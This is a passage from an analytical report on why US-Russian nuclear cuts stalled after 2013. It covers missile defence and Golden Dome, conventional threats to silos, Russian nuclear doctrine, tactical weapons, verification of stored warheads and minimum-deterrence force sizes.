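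The Obama administration was willing to sign a political statement that its defences were not aimed at Russia. NATO made such a declaration at its Chicago summit in May 2012, but the dispute continued. Medvedev called a statement without criteria "just empty words" and pointed out that legislators in some NATO countries openly described the system as directed against Russia. A later US president could also drop a political promise without breaking any law.

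However, a legal guarantee would have given Russia less security than its officials implied. The ABM Treaty was legally binding, yet Bush had left it lawfully by giving notice. A treaty would have helped Russia mainly through its criteria and inspections, which would have warned Moscow if the American system was becoming dangerous. The transparency offer of April 2013 would have supplied part of that warning without limiting American defences. Moscow's refusal to develop the offer is the best evidence that it wanted either a cap on those defences or a reason to avoid further cuts.

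### Could the interceptors reach Russian missiles?

Whether an interceptor can hit a long-range missile depends first on the interceptor's position, its speed and the delay before launch. The missile's engines burn for about three minutes, and its warheads then coast through space for most of the half-hour flight to the United States. Missiles from western Russia fly north-west over the Arctic. An interceptor in Poland starts beside or behind that path and is slower than the missile, so it must reach some point on the path before the missile has passed.

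The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) found that no interceptor with a speed of 5 km per second or less could engage Russia's long-range missiles from anywhere in Europe. The interceptors in the first three phases of the European plan were within that limit, but those in the fourth, at 5.5 km per second, were not. A later report by a joint committee of the American and Russian academies, *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (National Academy of Sciences, 2021), found that an interceptor in Poland would need a speed of more than 5.5 km per second to have any chance of reaching a missile flying to Washington from Vypolzovo, a base north-west of Moscow. Bush's ten interceptors, with speeds of 5.5 to 6 km per second, might have managed it in theory, so Russia had better physical grounds for objecting to his plan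 than to Obama's.

In Sankaran's model, an SM-3 IIB that left Poland the moment a Russian missile took off could intercept missiles from five bases in western Russia, but missiles from at least nine others would escape. No real system could react that quickly, because satellites need about 30 seconds to see a missile rise above the clouds, and radars must then track it before a computer can calculate where to aim. The radar at Fylingdales in Britain would begin tracking after about three minutes, according to sources Sankaran cites, including Dean Wilkening's 2012 article in *Survival*. Some Russian experts thought that a radar at Vardø in Norway could begin after 140 seconds.

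Sankaran took this Russian figure, the less favourable one for his argument, and added 15 seconds to calculate and launch, for a total delay of 155 seconds. With that delay, interceptors in Poland could not reach any Russian missile, and any delay over 45 seconds would have put the missiles out of their reach. SM-3 IIA interceptors on ships in the North Sea and the Barents Sea also failed with the same delay. For simplicity, his model assumed that missiles and interceptors reach full speed instantly. He also drew the trajectory diagram in the joint academies' study, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

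The Russian Defence Ministry disagreed. At a conference in Moscow in May 2012, Gerasimov, then deputy chief of the General Staff, showed a computer simulation in which missiles from the Kaluga, Saratov and Ivanovo regions flew towards New York and Los Angeles and the American system shot down most of them. Alexander Golts objected in The Moscow Times that the ministry had not published the data behind its calculations. His objection is fair, because nobody outside the ministry could check the speeds or delays it had assumed.

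Some of the strongest criticism came from retired Russian officers. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's land-based missile force, wrote with another retired general that interceptors in Romania could never reach missiles flying to the United States. They said interceptors in Poland could reach only missiles launched from the base at Kozelsk, in the Kaluga region, towards the East Coast. In the 2012 report summarised by Eurasia Daily Monitor, Yesin and his co-authors accused commentators of "excessive exaggeration" of American capabilities and concluded that the European system could not meaningfully weaken Russia's nuclear forces until at least 2020.

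Two American scientists, Butt and Postol, thought that Moscow had a technical case. Their 2011 report, *Upsetting the Reset*, found little reason for concern in the first two phases but warned that the last two could drive Russia out of New START. In simulations for a related 2011 factsheet from the Federation of American Scientists, interceptors with speeds of 4 to 4.5 km per second, including some on ships off Virginia and Florida, could in theory reach Russian and Chinese warheads. This does not contradict Sankaran's result for Poland, because an interceptor near the warhead's target has many minutes to prepare and meets the warhead head-on, so a short delay hardly matters. Moscow was interested in the movements of Aegis ships because they can sail to the American coast.

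An interceptor that can reach a warhead may still fail to destroy it, because in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The Russian experts noted that the European system had no solution to this problem. Butt and Postol also thought that the later phases would provoke Russia without providing a credible defence.

### 44 interceptors against 1,550 warheads

The United States also had larger interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its own territory, and planned to have 44 of them by 2017. New START allowed Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Even if every American interceptor destroyed one warhead, which nobody expected, the 44 would stop less than 3 percent of a full Russian attack. Russia had 68 interceptors of its own around Moscow.

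Russian analysts assumed a much lower success rate. Ruslan Pukhov wrote in The Moscow Times that 30 interceptors could probably take out seven or eight single-warhead missiles. At that rate, 44 interceptors would stop about 11. Another article in The Moscow Times assumed ten interceptors per warhead, so even 200 ideally placed SM-3 IIBs could stop no more than 20 warheads. NATO's deputy secretary general, Alexander Vershbow, said the alliance would need 20 times more interceptors to threaten Russia's forces, The Moscow Times reported.

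Comparing 44 American interceptors with the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed Russia somewhat overstates Russia's security. Russian planners must count the warheads that would survive an American first strike, and each interceptor matters more as that number falls. But Russia had hundreds of warheads on submarines and mobile missiles, so 44 unreliable interceptors could not have prevented devastating retaliation in 2013.

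### Fear of an unlimited system

The Russian analysts who dismissed the threat did so only for the next 10 to 15 years, in Pukhov's case, or up to 2020, in the case of Yesin's group. Medvedev said in 2011 that a missile defence system might weaken Russia's deterrent in six to eight years. Russia's new missiles would serve for decades, so its planners had to consider defences that did not yet exist. In August 2012 Putin complained of the "unilateral and totally unlimited deployment" of a global American system. The United States had confirmed in its 2010 statement that it would keep improving its defences, and Tauscher had ruled out any limit on their number.

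Sankaran accepted that this fear might be genuine. He wrote that SM-3 IIBs could have intercepted Russian missiles if the United States had put them on ships in northern seas and used a planned network of tracking satellites to cut their reaction time below 155 seconds. By 2013 the United States had cancelled both the interceptor and the satellites. Sankaran still suggested that Washington reassure Moscow by voluntarily limiting the reach of future interceptors and space-based sensors.

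Russia could have reversed a further cut in deployed warheads if American missile defences had grown unexpectedly. Interceptors and satellites take years to build, and Russia could watch much of that work. New START allowed it to withdraw on three months' notice, after which it could return stored warheads to its submarines within months. This ability to reverse a cut is the strongest reason to think that missile defence alone did not require Russia to refuse one in 2013.

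### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence of the kind Russian officials had said they feared. The executive order for the programme, now known as Golden Dome, called for protection against attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The 2012 National Academies study had taken it as settled policy that American defences were not meant to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, and had called a defence against one impractical because either country could overwhelm it with more missiles.

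The Pentagon's plan is narrower than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, described two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would combine existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. By 2035 it would add new technologies. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that could carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The difference suggests the Pentagon does not plan to stop a full Russian attack, though it has kept most of the design secret.

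Interceptors in orbit would change the military argument more than any other part of the programme. Those in Poland were too far away and too slow to catch Russian missiles. Satellites pass over Russia's missile bases, and one in the right place could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released warheads or decoys. But satellites keep moving, so only a small share would be near any base at a given moment. The United States would need a very large number to stop more than a few missiles launched together, and Russia could try to destroy them first.

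Twelve companies are developing prototypes of Golden Dome's orbital interceptors. They passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029 and the earliest purchases in 2030.

Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome in May 2025 as deeply destabilising. That September, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but warned that American missile defences, including interceptors in space, could undo the effort. Golden Dome came too late to explain Russia's refusal in 2013, but it supports Medvedev's view of political assurances, since a promise from Obama not to threaten Russia's deterrent would not have bound Trump. A treaty would have been harder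 to abandon, but Trump could have withdrawn from it, as Bush did from the ABM Treaty.

By late 2026 the programme had an operational site and had tested its command system twice, and officials still promised a first working capability by the summer of 2028. Its funding was less secure. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in a one-off budget law in 2025, and the programme had committed all of its money, its deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through another one-off law, which the Senate majority leader thought unlikely to pass. In November the Senate's defence appropriators supported the programme but criticised funding it through one-off laws. They proposed adding $9.4 billion to its regular budget and asked for an independent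 estimate of the total cost.

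## Why did Russia tie nuclear cuts to conventional weapons?

Missile defences matter most after a first strike, when the country that was attacked has few missiles left to fire. Russian officials therefore also worried about weapons that could destroy their missiles on the ground. Hours before Obama's Berlin speech, Putin said that other countries were developing precise conventional weapons whose strike capabilities "come close to strategic nuclear weapons", according to Acton's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Russia's Nuclear Forces* (2013).

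Moscow had two worries about conventional weapons. First, accurate American missiles might destroy Russian silos and command posts without a nuclear warhead. Second, NATO's armies and air forces were much stronger than Russia's, so Russia relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack that its other forces might not stop. The United States could have agreed to limit a few types of missile, but no nuclear treaty could make Russia's army as strong as NATO's.

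### Prompt global strike and the counting rules

*Silver Bullet?* (Acton, 2013), a Carnegie Endowment study, listed four possible uses for prompt global strike, the one-hour weapons Lavrov had objected to in June: attacking anti-satellite weapons, breaking through advanced defences, stopping a newly nuclear-armed country from using its arsenal, and killing terrorists. The Pentagon had not chosen among them. The Bush and Obama administrations had both raised the possibility of attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, but the only countries they named were North Korea and a nuclear-armed Iran. Russian planners had to consider that a weapon able to destroy North Korean missiles might also destroy Russian ones.

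An early plan would have put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles. Congress opposed it, partly because Russia could not have told a conventional Trident from a nuclear one in flight. The Pentagon then turned to boost-glide weapons, in which a rocket accelerates a glider to at least five times the speed of sound. The glider flies on through the upper atmosphere and can change course. The leading design in 2013 would have had a range of about 8,000 km.

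According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, New START counted every warhead on a deployed long-range ballistic missile towards its limit of 1,550, even if the warhead was conventional. The treaty had no such rule for other conventional weapons. In the preamble, the two governments also noted that conventionally armed ballistic missiles affect strategic stability.

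| Conventional weapon | Counted under New START? |
|---|---|
| Warhead on an existing type of long-range ballistic missile | Yes, like a nuclear warhead |
| Boost-glide weapon | No, in the American view |
| Cruise missile on a ship or attack submarine | No |
| Bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons | No, if visibly different from nuclear bombers |

The Senate's resolution approving New START required the president to list every conventional weapon of strategic range under development and say whether the treaty limited it (*Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, Congressional Record, 2010). The White House reported back on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty took effect. Collina explained in *U.S. Alters Non-Nuclear Prompt-Strike Plan* that the Pentagon would no longer pursue traditional ballistic missiles for non-nuclear prompt strikes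 but would continue with gliders. Other countries would be less likely to mistake a glider for a nuclear attack, and gliders would not count under New START.

This choice did not mean the United States planned a large force. James Miller, a Pentagon official, had told senators that conventional warheads on ballistic missiles should be only a "niche capability", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No*. But Moscow had no treaty limit to rely on if a later administration wanted hundreds of gliders.

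### How to destroy a silo without a nuclear warhead

A silo is a vertical concrete and steel shaft with a heavy door at ground level. A nuclear warhead can miss by 100 metres and still destroy the missile inside, but a conventional weapon has to land within a few metres. It can break through the door and hit the missile, or burrow into the ground beside the shaft and explode, crushing the wall or shaking the missile hard enough to wreck it.

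Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the distance from the target within which half the weapons land. They also estimate a lethal radius, the greatest distance at which a miss still destroys the target. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, uses the standard formula for the chance that one weapon succeeds:

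chance = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent. If it is twice the CEP, the chance is 94 percent.

Acton estimated that a glider's penetrating warhead would need a CEP of about 3 metres for a 90 percent chance of destroying a Russian SS-18 missile in its silo. The formula then implies a lethal radius of about 5.5 metres, which is plausible because the shaft has a radius of about 3 metres and the explosion would leave a crater less than 4 metres in radius in hard rock. If Russia jammed the satellite navigation signals that guide the weapon, doubling its CEP to 6 metres, the chance would fall to 44 percent, and the attacker would need four weapons per silo to get back to 90 percent.

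A glider would also have to slow down before impact, because a penetrator that strikes the ground at much more than 1,000 metres per second can bend or shatter. Slowing down would make the glider easier to shoot down. Acton concluded that there were good reasons to doubt that prompt weapons would seriously threaten Russian silos. Arms Control Wonk's earlier *Can CTM Bust Russian Silos?* (2009) quotes the analyst Dennis Gormley, who was more sceptical. He found that a penetrator on a Trident missile would have to land within 5 inches of the centre of a domed silo cover. His figure assumes a particular penetrator design that must strike almost exactly at a right angle, whereas Acton assumed that any direct hit would get through the silo door.

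Snyder's results for slower missiles were much less reassuring for Russia. He compared the ground shock from a buried conventional explosion with that from a nuclear blast, and calculated the chance that a single American missile would destroy a Russian silo.

| Weapon | Warhead | Assumed CEP | Chance of destroying a Russian silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile, from ships or submarines | Conventional | 2–4 m | 80 to nearly 100% |
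| JASSM cruise missile, from aircraft | Conventional | 2–4 m | 59–99% |
| Trident missile, W76-1 warhead | Nuclear, 90 kilotons | 90 m | 89% |
| Minuteman III missile, W87 warhead | Nuclear, 300 kilotons | 120 m | 96% |

On these figures, the United States already had large numbers of weapons that no treaty limited and that could destroy a silo about as reliably as a nuclear warhead. The result depends heavily on accuracy. The US government has said that its precision weapons have a CEP of less than 3 metres, but it is unclear how well they would perform without satellite navigation. Snyder also had no public data on the springs that protect a missile from shock, so he had to model them, and he did not estimate how many cruise missiles Russian air defences would shoot down. In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) similarly concluded that gliders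 could match nuclear ballistic missiles against silos if the gliders achieved their designers' accuracy goals.

### Could conventional weapons disarm Russia?

Destroying one silo is much easier than disarming a country. Tomahawks fly about 1,600 km at less than the speed of sound, so a flight of that length takes almost two hours. Plesch (2024) put the most remote Russian missile base, at Barnaul in Siberia, about 2,300 km from the nearest waters that a foreign navy could lawfully use, which is beyond the Tomahawk's range. Aircraft would have to fly deep into defended airspace to attack it. An attack on all the silos would also need hundreds of missiles. Russia would be more likely to detect an attack that large, and could launch its own missiles before the attacking ones arrived.

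Russia's other nuclear weapons would be harder to destroy. About a fifth of its roughly 1,050 land-based strategic warheads were on mobile launchers in 2013, Acton wrote. American aircraft flew 1,460 sorties against Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, with no confirmed kills. Tracking such launchers across Russia would take a fleet of radar satellites, and the United States had cancelled its most promising programme for such satellites in 2008. Conventional land-attack missiles could not hit submarines at sea.

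Some analysts still think a disarming strike is possible. *Masters of the Air*, a study Plesch co-wrote, claimed the United States and its allies could neutralise all of Russia's and China's nuclear launch sites in about two hours. Matt Shoemaker, a former American intelligence officer, called this "an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence" in Straight Arrow News' *US could eliminate Russia and China's nuclear capabilities in 2 hours*. Plesch's slides listed finding hidden mobile launchers among the remaining obstacles, though he thought 30 years of progress in tracking had been revolutionary. He also suggested that an attacker might only need to block a silo's exit. That would delay the launch and require less accuracy, but it would not help against mobile launchers. Another Carnegie study, *Entanglement*, judged that the success of such a strike with cruise missiles,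 gliders and missile defences would be "highly questionable".

Russian officials had worried about this possibility since NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Snyder reports that late in the Clinton presidency, American diplomats learned of a calculation by Russian experts that the United States could destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic arsenal with nuclear and precision conventional weapons together. In 2007 Anatoly Antonov, then the Foreign Ministry's disarmament chief, described prompt global strike combined with missile defence as a way to dominate the world. Russian planners imagined a surprise attack in peacetime, with the jammers off, the submarines in port and the mobile missiles in their garages, whereas American planners expected any attack to come in a crisis, when Russia would be on alert.

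Russia also worried about its command posts. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center (2013), Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist who spoke alongside Acton in Moscow in October 2013, thought Russia would see gliders as an ideal weapon for killing its leaders. Satellites would detect the rocket's launch, but the glider would then fly too low for early-warning radars and could turn towards any of several targets. Russia might not have enough warning to launch its missiles before they were hit. A handful of gliders could do this, so Arbatov did not think counting them under a treaty would solve the problem.

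Other Russian experts were less alarmed. Three argued in a military journal in 2015 that the power of conventional cruise missiles was illusory, even assuming that every direct hit on a silo cover destroyed the missile below. The government's purchases also fit poorly with a fear of attacks on silos. Acton advised Russia to invest in mobile missiles and to reconsider its planned heavy silo missile, since putting many warheads in one silo makes it a more attractive target. Russia built the heavy missile anyway. A heavy missile can carry more decoys and warheads past missile defences, so Russia may have feared those defences more than attacks on its silos.

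Acton thought that Washington and Moscow could deal with much of this problem. A new treaty could count all prompt weapons, and the United States would give up little because it had not yet bought any. In the meantime, the two countries could exchange data on purchases and deployments, and their scientists could detonate a weapon next to a model silo door to settle the technical dispute. But he wrote that Washington would not accept binding limits on long-range cruise missiles, which American forces used in ordinary wars. Snyder later found that these missiles were the most dangerous to silos.

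A limit has also become harder to design since 2013. Snyder lists Britain as an owner of Tomahawks, and Australia, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands as buyers. Poland and Finland have the JASSM. A cap on American missiles alone would not cover these countries' missiles. Russia has built long-range cruise missiles, which it first used in Syria in 2015, so Washington now has a reason to want limits too.

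### NATO's armies and Russia's nuclear doctrine

Russia also worried about having weaker conventional forces, as NATO had during much of the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe then, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. In 1982 Moscow promised not to use nuclear weapons first. After its alliance and the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia dropped the promise in 1993. Its official documents have since set out when it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

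| Year | Document | Conventional attack that could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Military Doctrine | Large-scale aggression in situations critical to national security |
| 2010 | Military Doctrine | Aggression that threatens the existence of the state |
| 2014 | Military Doctrine | The same |
| 2020 | Basic Principles on Nuclear Deterrence | The same, or an attack on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response |
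| 2024 | Basic Principles on Nuclear Deterrence | Aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or the massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border |

In 2010, the year Russia signed New START, its military doctrine set a stricter condition for nuclear use than the 2000 doctrine had. Two later changes loosened that condition. The 2020 clause on critical sites closely matches Russia's fear of a conventional strike on its silos and command posts. The 2014 doctrine had already listed prompt global strike among the military dangers to Russia and added conventional weapons as a means of deterrence.

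These documents are also messages to NATO, and a government may exaggerate its readiness to use nuclear weapons to frighten its enemies. But Russia's forces match the written policy. Since the Cold War ended, Russia has developed various shorter-range nuclear options to offset its conventional disadvantages against NATO, according to an analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025). In a study for the Pentagon, *An Assessment of the U.S.-Russia Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons Balance*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2021) noted that Russia could load tactical nuclear weapons onto ships, submarines and ground units close to the fighting. They thought that weaknesses in Russia's conventional forces might lead its General Staff to recommend using these weapons.

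### The balance before and after the invasion of Ukraine

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2013 the United States spent $640 billion on its armed forces and Russia spent $88 billion. In 2024 the figures were $997 billion and $149 billion, and NATO's members together spent about $1.5 trillion. These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Russia pays much less for soldiers and weapons and because the American totals include forces committed to Asia and the Middle East. Russia could have had more troops in place than NATO during the first days or weeks of a war near its borders, but NATO's advantage would have grown in a longer war as reinforcements arrived.

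The war in Ukraine has changed this balance in both directions. Russia has lost thousands of tanks and other armoured vehicles. It has also used up much of its stock of precision missiles, and Snyder wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how quickly Russia could replace them. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, which more than doubled Russia's land border with the alliance. But Russia has also expanded its army, moved its arms industry to wartime production and gained experience with drones that most NATO armies lack.

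Conventional weapons have also hit Russian nuclear forces during the war. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases, and American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft, including long-range bombers. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, although its published policy listed attacks on critical military sites as possible grounds for using them. The attacks showed that a country with no nuclear weapons could damage part of a strategic arsenal without cruise missiles or gliders, though they did not come close to disarming Russia.

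As long as Russia's conventional forces are weaker than NATO's, it has good reason to keep its tactical nuclear weapons. Snyder expects Russia to prioritize rebuilding its precision missiles. If it succeeds, it may depend less on nuclear weapons in a war with NATO, though NATO would then face a larger conventional threat.

### Tactical weapons on each side

The gap in conventional forces explains why tactical weapons became the hardest item on the American list. Russia has nearly 1,800 of them and the United States about 200, half of those in Europe. Estimates of the Russian total used to vary even more than they do now. In the New START debate of 19 December 2010, a senator cited one estimate of about 2,000 and another of 5,390 (Congressional Record, 2010). The larger number probably included many weapons no longer in service.

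In *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Congress, Woolf (2015) wrote that some analysts and legislators expected the imbalance in tactical weapons to matter more as long-range arsenals shrank. Under Obama's proposal, Russia would have had about 1,033 deployed strategic warheads and nearly twice as many tactical ones. Chambers and colleagues did not think Russia's tactical weapons would help it much in destroying American nuclear forces, particularly submarines at sea. They worried more about a war in Europe. Russia might fire a few tactical weapons and expect NATO to back down, because NATO's only tactical nuclear weapons were bombs dropped from aircraft and it would hesitate to use strategic missiles.

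The Obama administration said in 2010 that its next agreement with Russia should cover all nuclear weapons, strategic or tactical, deployed or stored. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, on the condition that within a year of the treaty's entry into force the president seek talks with Russia to reduce the gap in tactical weapons and to secure and cut them verifiably. He also had to certify that these talks would not cover missile defence.

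The condition bound only the American president. Heritage Foundation's *Beware the Next U.S.–Russian Arms Control Treaty* described it as an order to begin negotiations within a year, but the president only had to seek them, and Russia could refuse. Senator George LeMieux had proposed writing the obligation into the treaty itself, which would have bound both countries (Congressional Record, 2010). Russia would have had to agree to the new text and might have reopened other parts of the deal. The Senate left the treaty unchanged.

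By excluding missile defence, the senators also removed something Russia might have wanted in return. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate limits on tactical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

### The American bombs in Europe

Moscow had a reasonable argument for demanding that the United States first withdraw its tactical nuclear bombs from Europe and that NATO dismantle their storage sites. The bombs could reach Russian territory, whereas Russia kept its tactical weapons on its own soil, far from the United States. But Washington had little else to trade. If it had removed the bombs first, it would have entered the talks with no tactical weapons abroad and asked Russia to give up most of its own without offering anything comparable. After a withdrawal, Russia could also move its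 weapons back to the border by road or rail, while American bombs would have to cross the Atlantic to sites that NATO had dismantled.

The United States could not have withdrawn its nuclear bombs from Europe, as Russia demanded, without a serious dispute in NATO. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2013 that a few eastern members were already blocking any change. These countries valued the bombs as proof that the United States would defend them. In 2010 NATO had adopted the aim of getting Russia to be more open about its nuclear weapons in Europe and to move them away from members' territory (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2012). Each side was therefore asking the other to move its weapons back first.

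In 2023 Putin said that Russia had placed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. This weakened Russia's argument that every country should keep such weapons on its own territory. It also made a more equal trade possible, in which Russia would remove its weapons from Belarus and the United States would remove its bombs from some or all of its European bases.

### Counting warheads in storage

Even if the two governments had agreed on a number, they would have had trouble checking it. Earlier treaties relied on counting large objects that are hard to hide. Satellites can detect silos, submarines and bombers, and a new long-range missile needs flight tests that others can detect. According to the Arms Control Association, New START stopped tracking a warhead after its removal from a launcher. The treaty's methods would therefore miss most tactical warheads, which are kept in storage.

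A treaty that covered them would have to follow the warheads themselves. Pomper, Alberque and colleagues (2022) described this as a significant change from all earlier agreements. Suppose that a country declares 1,000 stored warheads at ten depots. Inspectors could check the number at each depot and put a tamper-proof tag on every container. They would then have to solve two further problems:

- **Is a container's content really a warhead?** New START inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, which only required them to find no unusual radiation. To confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, they would need detailed measurements that could reveal its design. Researchers have worked on devices that take the measurements internally and show only a "yes" or "no", but both countries would have to trust the device.
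- **Are there warheads elsewhere?** A warhead is small enough to fit in a van. If the country kept another 100 at an eleventh site, visits to the ten declared depots would never find them. An inspector could only look for other signs, such as special guards, or compare the declaration with old production records.

A hidden reserve of 100 warheads would matter little between countries with thousands, but it would matter far more after deep cuts.

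The United States and Russia came closest to an agreement limiting all warheads in October 2020. Russia's Foreign Ministry offered to freeze the total number of warheads on each side for a year if the United States extended New START for the same period and made no further demands. The Trump administration wanted to define and verify the freeze, and the talks ended without a deal. Moscow had accepted in principle that one limit could cover every warhead, including tactical ones, but had not agreed to let inspectors into its depots.

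### What each side could not accept

The two lists of demands overlapped very little, and most of the items on them affected weapons that one side considered essential.

| Demand | Made by | Why the other side refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cut tactical weapons without discussing missile defence | US Senate | Russia would give up its main numerical advantage while NATO kept its conventional one |
| Move tactical weapons away from NATO's borders | NATO | Russia keeps them to offset the NATO forces near those borders |
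| Inspect warhead depots | United States | Russia would have to open some of its most secret sites |
| Limit long-range cruise missiles | Russia | The United States uses them in conventional wars around the world |
| Remove American bombs from Europe before talks | Russia | NATO's eastern members objected, and Washington would lose what it had to trade |
| Correct the imbalance in conventional forces | Russia | NATO would have to reduce many members' armies, or let Russia build up its own |

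The United States could also have agreed to count gliders, and both countries could have exchanged data on cruise missiles. A single ceiling on all warheads would have let each side cut different types. On the 2026 estimates, a ceiling of 3,500 would require Russia to remove 900 warheads from its military stockpile and the United States 200. Russia could cut tactical warheads, and the United States could cut stored strategic warheads that it could otherwise upload. Because Russia would give up more than four times as many warheads, it would probably also ask for limits on conventional weapons or missile defence, which the Senate would have to approve.

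The Biden administration and Russia opened a new dialogue on strategic stability in 2021 but had the same disagreement. The United States wanted an agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons. Russia wanted to discuss nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together, along with missile defence and space. The dialogue ended in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, before the two sides had made a specific trade.

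## How few warheads can two rivals safely keep?

Even without disputes over missile defence and conventional weapons, either country could have refused Obama's offer if it thought that about 1,000 warheads were too few to deter the other. How many a country needs depends on what it wants its warheads to do and how many would survive an attack.

Supporters of minimum deterrence, which the Pentagon rejected in 2013, usually say that a few hundred warheads or fewer are enough for retaliation. American governments have instead planned for counterforce, which requires more.

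In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's standard was that the United States should be able to absorb a first strike and still kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *How To Think about Nuclear Forces and Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2011), a paper for the Pentagon. A congressional commission found a different standard in 2009, when the need to match Russia still largely determined the size of the American arsenal. The commission thought equality mattered mainly for appearances, because it reassured allies and discouraged rivals.

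### Retaliation as the only task

In *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009) proposed that the United States keep nuclear weapons only to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The American stockpile had fallen from more than 32,000 warheads in 1966 to about 5,200 in 2009. They attributed this decline to the armed forces giving up nuclear tasks, such as artillery and air defence, that had proved unworkable or that conventional weapons did better. Counterforce was the main task left, and it required accurate warheads that could launch within minutes. A force meant only for retaliation could be slower, less accurate and much smaller. They thought 1,000 warheads would be more than enough at first, and a few hundred later.

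To see what a small force could do, a study of minimal deterrence modelled an attack on twelve industrial sites, including power plants and refineries, chosen to avoid cities. A dozen typical warheads could still cause more than a million casualties, although much less powerful ones would reduce that number substantially. *Pravda* reported that the United States was going to aim its missiles at twelve Russian economic sites, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* pointed out that the list was only an example.

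Pentagon officials also thought the number of warheads needed depended on the tasks assigned to them. In 2009 they concluded the arsenal could not shrink much unless Obama scaled back the war plan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Study Calls for New U.S. Nuclear Weapons Targeting Policy*. In 1997 Bill Clinton had to change Ronald Reagan's 17-year-old guidance before Strategic Command could plan for the force level that the Moscow Treaty later adopted.

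Obama's officials reportedly considered at least three ranges for deployed strategic warheads: 1,000 to 1,100, 700 to 800, and 300 to 400 (MPR News' *Panel calls for steep cuts in US nukes* (2012)). The one-third cut Obama proposed in 2013 matched the highest range.

### Plans for 311 and 900 warheads

Some supporters of low numbers worked for the armed forces. In *Remembrance of Things Past*, Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010) argued that the United States needed only 311 warheads. Saltzman was a colonel who ran the strategic plans division at Air Force headquarters, and the other two taught at Air Force schools. They would have kept 100 missiles in silos and 192 on submarines, with one warhead each, and 19 B-2 bombers. They assumed that every government wants to survive, that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, and that additional warheads soon stop adding to that caution.

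*Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010), by the same three authors, explained the number. If a surprise attack destroyed half of the force, the United States could still strike back with more than 150 warheads. They compared this with the view of McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history" and a hundred on a hundred cities unthinkable. This version of the plan had eight submarines, with four in port at any time, so a more successful attack that destroyed the ports, every silo and every bomber would leave 96 warheads at sea, close to Bundy's hundred. In their earlier article, they had argued that the United States could make the cut even if Russia did not, because a Russian first strike would leave Russia's own cities at risk.

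Their historical evidence is mixed. They estimated that China had about 400 warheads, with only about 30 on missiles that could reach the continental United States, and argued that this was enough to deter Washington. They also noted that India and Pakistan fought three wars before both had nuclear weapons and only a limited one, at Kargil in 1999, after both had tested them, though they admitted that Kargil was a close call. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is better evidence for their view that a small arsenal can deter a larger one, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and its leaders still looked for a way to avoid war.

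In May 2012 a commission for Global Zero, a group that wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, proposed a US force of 900 warheads by 2022. General James Cartwright, who had led Strategic Command under George W. Bush, chaired the commission, and Chuck Hagel was a member. According to the Arms Control Association's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*, half of the warheads would be in storage. Of the 450 deployed, 360 would be on submarines and 90 on bombers, and the United States would scrap its land-based missiles. Crews would need 24 to 72 hours to make the weapons ready to launch.

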